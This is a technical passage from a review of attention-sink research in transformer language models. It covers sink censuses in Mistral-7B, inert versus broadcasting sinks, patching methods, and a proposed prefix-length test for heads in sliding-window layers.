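*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) records where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in ordinary prose. The data covered 102,400 queries in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. Likely sinks received 59.8% of all attention. Their share was 35% to 39% at layers 0 and 13, and 84% at layer 2.

Oskin defines sinks broadly, as the start token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention in a passage. A token that many heads read for its content could meet the last criterion, so the 59.8% attributed to sinks may include some reading. It may also leave out some resting, because distant function tokens, such as commas and articles, received 17.3% of the remaining attention, or about 7% of the total, and Oskin thinks they work much like sinks.

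Most heads divide their attention between sinks and other tokens most of the time, so the 60% average is not the share of time that heads rest. The median head gave at least 90% of its attention to sinks on only 3.8% of queries, though a quarter of heads did so on at least 22.6% of queries.

To find out what the attention on sinks does, Oskin moved it from the sinks to the head's last 64 tokens, spread evenly, so that it added an average of recent text to the head's output. At layers 0 and 8, this hurt the model more than zeroing the head did. The example above shows why this can happen. Spreading the attention on the start token over ordinary tokens changes the head's contribution by 0.234, while zeroing the head changes it by only 0.046.

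The result supports the view that sinks keep heads quiet. It is weaker evidence that the sinks hold nothing useful, because an average of 64 unrelated values could do harm even if the sink's own value were useful. Zeroing only the sinks' values would test this directly. The passages were so short that the start token was always in reach, so the census doesn't show where heads rest without it.

In Mistral-7B, the first newline is a second strong sink, which could hide the effect of masking the start token. At layer 2, the start token's residual-stream vector is 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's is 712 times as long, while later newlines have vectors of ordinary length. If a researcher masks only the start token, much of the attention it received may move to the first newline, making the start token look unimportant. The first newline might also explain why Mistral-7B-v0.3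 does so well without its start marker, but this is a guess.

Another of Oskin's experiments shows how an intervention can break a sink by accident. For every key more than 1,024 tokens old, he kept only the 15 fastest of the 64 pairs of dimensions that the rotary code rotates. The sink's share of attention fell from 45.9% to 0.05%, the loss rose by 6.85 nats, and the model found none of 30 facts planted in the text. Oskin attributes the failure to the lost sink, which would mean the result isn't evidence that the slower pairs are needed to locate facts. He has separate evidence for their role from a test that kept only the 15 slowest pairs, in which the model found all 38 planted facts.

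A head's output is usually a better indicator of whether it is resting than its attention pattern. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) scored heads in several ways and zeroed those that looked inactive while the models answered MMLU questions. On average, the models stayed within 1% of their original accuracy with more than 12% of their heads zeroed. A score based on first-token attention would have identified fewer than 5%. For most models, the best score was the average norm of the head's output.

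In local layers, measuring output length can miss a resting head, as the BERT gradient test can, because a head that rests on an ordinary token can produce a long output vector.

### Inert sinks and broadcasting sinks

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds of sink that look alike in an attention map. An inert sink has a value vector near zero, so attention to it is a no-op. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, which the head adds to the residual stream at many positions. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches that can all attend to each other.

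They first trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions, the head had to write nothing. At the others, it had to cancel the vector already there. After training, positions where the head should write nothing gave 99.29% of their attention to the first token, compared with 1.22% at the other positions. The first token's value had a length of 0.063 after the output matrix, compared with 7.872 for an ordinary value. They then intervened on this sink:

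| Intervention | Task error | Output change where the head should write nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | – |
| Zero the sink's value | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Use the sink's value from another example | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| Use an ordinary value from another example | 0.500 | 0.979 |
| Mask the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 |

Masking the sink made the error almost eight times larger, even though we had found by zeroing its value that it held nothing the task needed. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one increased the error even more. Masking spreads the attention over several ordinary values, which partly cancel because the vectors are random. The change from masking was about half as large as the change from inserting a single ordinary value, as we would expect from averaging about four values.

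For the broadcasting sink, they trained a network with two attention layers. Every position had to add a transformed copy of one selected vector, whose position varied between examples. Both layers learned to attend strongly to the selected position. To find out which layer carried the content, Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value with the value of the selected vector in another example. They then measured how close the output came to the original target and to the other example's content:

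| Intervention | Layer 1: error on original target | Layer 1: error on swapped target | Layer 2: error on original target | Layer 2: error on swapped target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Zero the sink's value | 4.37 | 6.88 | 3.07 | 3.15 |
| Use the sink's value from another example | 0.10 | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Use an ordinary value from another example | 0.26 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 2.12 |
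| Mask the sink | 0.59 | 2.54 | 2.27 | 2.33 |

Zeroing the sink in layer 1 has a larger effect than zeroing the sink in layer 2, but the swap shows that only the layer 2 sink carries the content that reaches the output. When that sink received the other example's value, the network produced nearly the right answer for the other example. Zeroing shows that the network needs something at that position, but not that the head is transmitting specific information.

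In pretrained vision transformers, inert sinks responded to these interventions as they did in the small model. Broadcasting sinks were sensitive to zeroing and masking, but swapping in a value from another image's sink had much less effect than swapping in an ordinary value. In the tested heads, these sinks seem to write nearly the same vector for every image. Later layers depend on that vector, so a head that attends to a broadcasting sink isn't idle, but it isn't reading the image either. A windowed head that falls back on commas or line breaks could behave the same way.

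Fesser and colleagues sort sinks without intervening by using two measurements. One is the length of the sink's value relative to other values, with a ratio below 0.2 indicating an inert sink. The other is the stable rank of the matrix $U$ that holds the head's output at every position:

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It is close to 1 when every position receives a multiple of the same vector. A stable rank close to 1 and a value vector of ordinary length together indicate broadcasting.

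In a local layer, researchers should calculate the stable rank over a short stretch of text, using queries that share the same sink. Substitute sinks leave the window as the text goes on, so a long text may have many of them in succession. If their values differ, the stable rank over the whole text will be well above 1, even if each sink broadcasts a single vector to the queries whose windows include it.

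A vision transformer trained with an output gate had no inert sinks and 3.80 broadcasting sinks per image, compared with 0.25 and 0.09 in the ordinary model. The fall in inert sinks depended on how strictly Fesser and colleagues defined a sink, but the rise in broadcasting sinks did not. Each figure comes from one training run. Still, a sink that remains in a gated language model may well write something that later layers use.

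### Swapping outputs and patching edges

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested attention heads in Gemma 2 (9B), a model with local layers, by replacing their outputs. They gave the model sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3, followed by a new sum to complete in the same way. With 16 examples, the model gave the answer that was one too high in 86% of cases. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with outputs from a prompt with ordinary sums, the model switched to ordinary addition in every case. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

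Their search also found heads in the last two layers that attend mainly to the current token and the start token. One of these layers is local, since Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers. Replacing the outputs of these heads affected the answer, and other heads had already written information about the task into the values that these heads use. Attention to the current token can therefore be part of a computation, even if the head might look like it is resting on an attention map.

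Swapping a head's whole output doesn't show which token mattered. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a way to estimate this for each pair of positions. It starts with a prompt and a counterfactual prompt in which some relevant detail differs. For one head and one pair of positions, the method substitutes a value, key or query from the counterfactual, recalculates the head's output, and estimates the effect on the answer as

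$$\Delta \approx (h_t^* - h_t)\cdot \nabla_{h_t} \mathcal{M}$$

where $h_t^*$ is the recalculated output and $\mathcal{M}$ is a score for the answer, such as the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. A value patch leaves the attention weights unchanged. For a key or query patch, the method recalculates the softmax, so the estimate includes any attention that moves to other tokens.

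The three patches can help distinguish resting from reading. Suppose the two prompts have different subjects. If a head reads the subject, patching the subject's value should change the answer, and patching its key may change whether the head attends to it. If a head rests on the start token, patching that token's key or value should do nothing, because both are the same in the two prompts. A head that attends to a comma after the subject is harder to classify, because the comma's value may carry some information about the subject.

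Earlier methods often add up an edge's effects across all positions, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges for a task in GPT-2 with and without this cancellation. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. Cancellation could be a particular problem in local layers, where a head's effect may change once the start token leaves its window.

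### When prompts differ in length

To combine results from prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the year. They add up the effects between each pair of spans and average the totals over all prompts. In a local layer with a 128-token window, however, the last token can attend to a subject 100 tokens back but not to one 150 tokens back.

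Suppose the subject has an effect of 0.4 whenever it is visible, and it is visible in half of the prompts. The connection is strong in that half and impossible in the rest, but the average effect of 0.2 makes it look weak in every prompt.

Length also affects heads that don't read the subject. In the earlier example, a resting head contributed 0.046 with the start token in view and 0.298 when the start token was out of view and the head rested on a comma. Comparing a 120-token prompt with a 140-token prompt in gpt-oss could therefore show a difference in the last token's local attention that is unrelated to their content. The sink logit should reduce this difference but may not remove it. If the longer prompts also tend to contain a certain kind of subject, researchers could mistake the effect of the window for an effect of the subject.

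GPT-2 has no sliding windows, so this problem didn't arise in the experiments on it. In a windowed model, researchers can avoid it by pairing prompts of equal length and recording which spans each query can attend to. They should average results only over prompts where those spans are the same, and treat any edge the window cuts as missing, rather than as having zero effect.

### A prefix-length test

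A researcher can also test a head by keeping the end of the prompt fixed and lengthening the text before it until the start token leaves the window. No published study appears to have done this with plain text. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues shrank an image to bring earlier text back into Gemma 4's windows, but that also changed how many image tokens competed for attention.

Let the fixed ending have $L$ tokens, including the question, and the prefix have $p$ tokens, including the start token. The total length is $n = p + L$, and the last query can no longer attend to the start token once $n = w+1$. For Gemma 3, with $w = 1{,}024$ and an ending of 300 tokens, the prefix could grow from about 400 to 2,000 tokens. The most useful comparison is between $n = 1{,}024$ and $n = 1{,}025$. The last query can attend to 1,024 tokens in both cases, but in the second, one filler token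 replaces the start token.

The rest of the ending gradually loses access to the start token as $n$ increases. At $n = 1{,}025$, only the last query has lost access, while at $n = 1{,}324$ no token in the ending can attend to the start token. Any change between these lengths could come from the last query's own attention or from altered keys and values in the ending.

At each length, researchers would record three things for every local head at the last position: the share of attention on each token, the length and direction of the output, and how much the answer changes when they replace the output with its mean for prompts of that length. The questions should include some whose answer is in the ending and some that give the head nothing to retrieve. The possible outcomes are:

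| What the head does | Attention when the start token leaves | Output | Effect of mean ablation on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Stays on the matching token in the ending | Hardly changes | Clear at both lengths |
| Rests without a substitute | Moves to a null option or spreads over the window | Stays small or nearly constant | Small at both lengths |
| Rests on a substitute | Moves to one or a few ordinary tokens | Changes, usually growing, and follows the substitute's value | Small at first, possibly larger afterwards |

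A substitute token may affect the answer only because its value is unsuitable. To distinguish this from reading, researchers can change the token's content while keeping the correct answer the same, or swap in the head's output from an equally long prompt. If the head is reading, swapping in its output from a prompt with a different fact should move the answer towards that fact. If the head is resting on a substitute, the swap may disturb the answer but should not favour the other fact.

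The main confound is that global layers also attend to the longer prefix. The filler adds terms to their softmax denominators and may contain information that affects the question. Their outputs enter the residual stream, so a head in a later local layer can change even if its own window had no effect. This influence should be small between $n = 1{,}024$ and $n = 1{,}025$, because the filler grows by only one token. Comparing two lengths well above 1,324 would show how much the global layers contribute, since the start token is then outside the local window of every token in the ending at both lengths.

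A stronger control would let the last query in one local head attend to the start token again, leaving the text and the global layers unchanged. Researchers would add the start token's key and value to that head's softmax and give it a position just inside the window, much as StreamingLLM does. If the head then stops attending to its new target and its output returns to what it was with a short prefix, the missing start token caused the change. If the head still attends to the same token, that token may be a match or a default target that receives more attention than the start token.

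Changing the prefix also changes every later token's position number, but this is unlikely to matter in a model with rotary codes. When Oskin shifted whole sequences by up to a million positions, the most likely next token changed at no more than one of 256 positions. He tested full-attention models, so it would be worth repeating a similar check in the windowed model.

The choice of filler matters more because its first newline could become a second sink, as in Mistral-7B, and stay in the window after the start token has left. Researchers could use filler without newlines or keep the first newline close to the start so that it leaves soon after the start token. They should also repeat the test with several fillers. Gemma-3-4B has 232 heads in its local layers, so testing each one separately at the 5% level would flag about 12 by chance even if none had changed. Researchers could select the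 heads that appear to change on one set of prompts and retest them on another.
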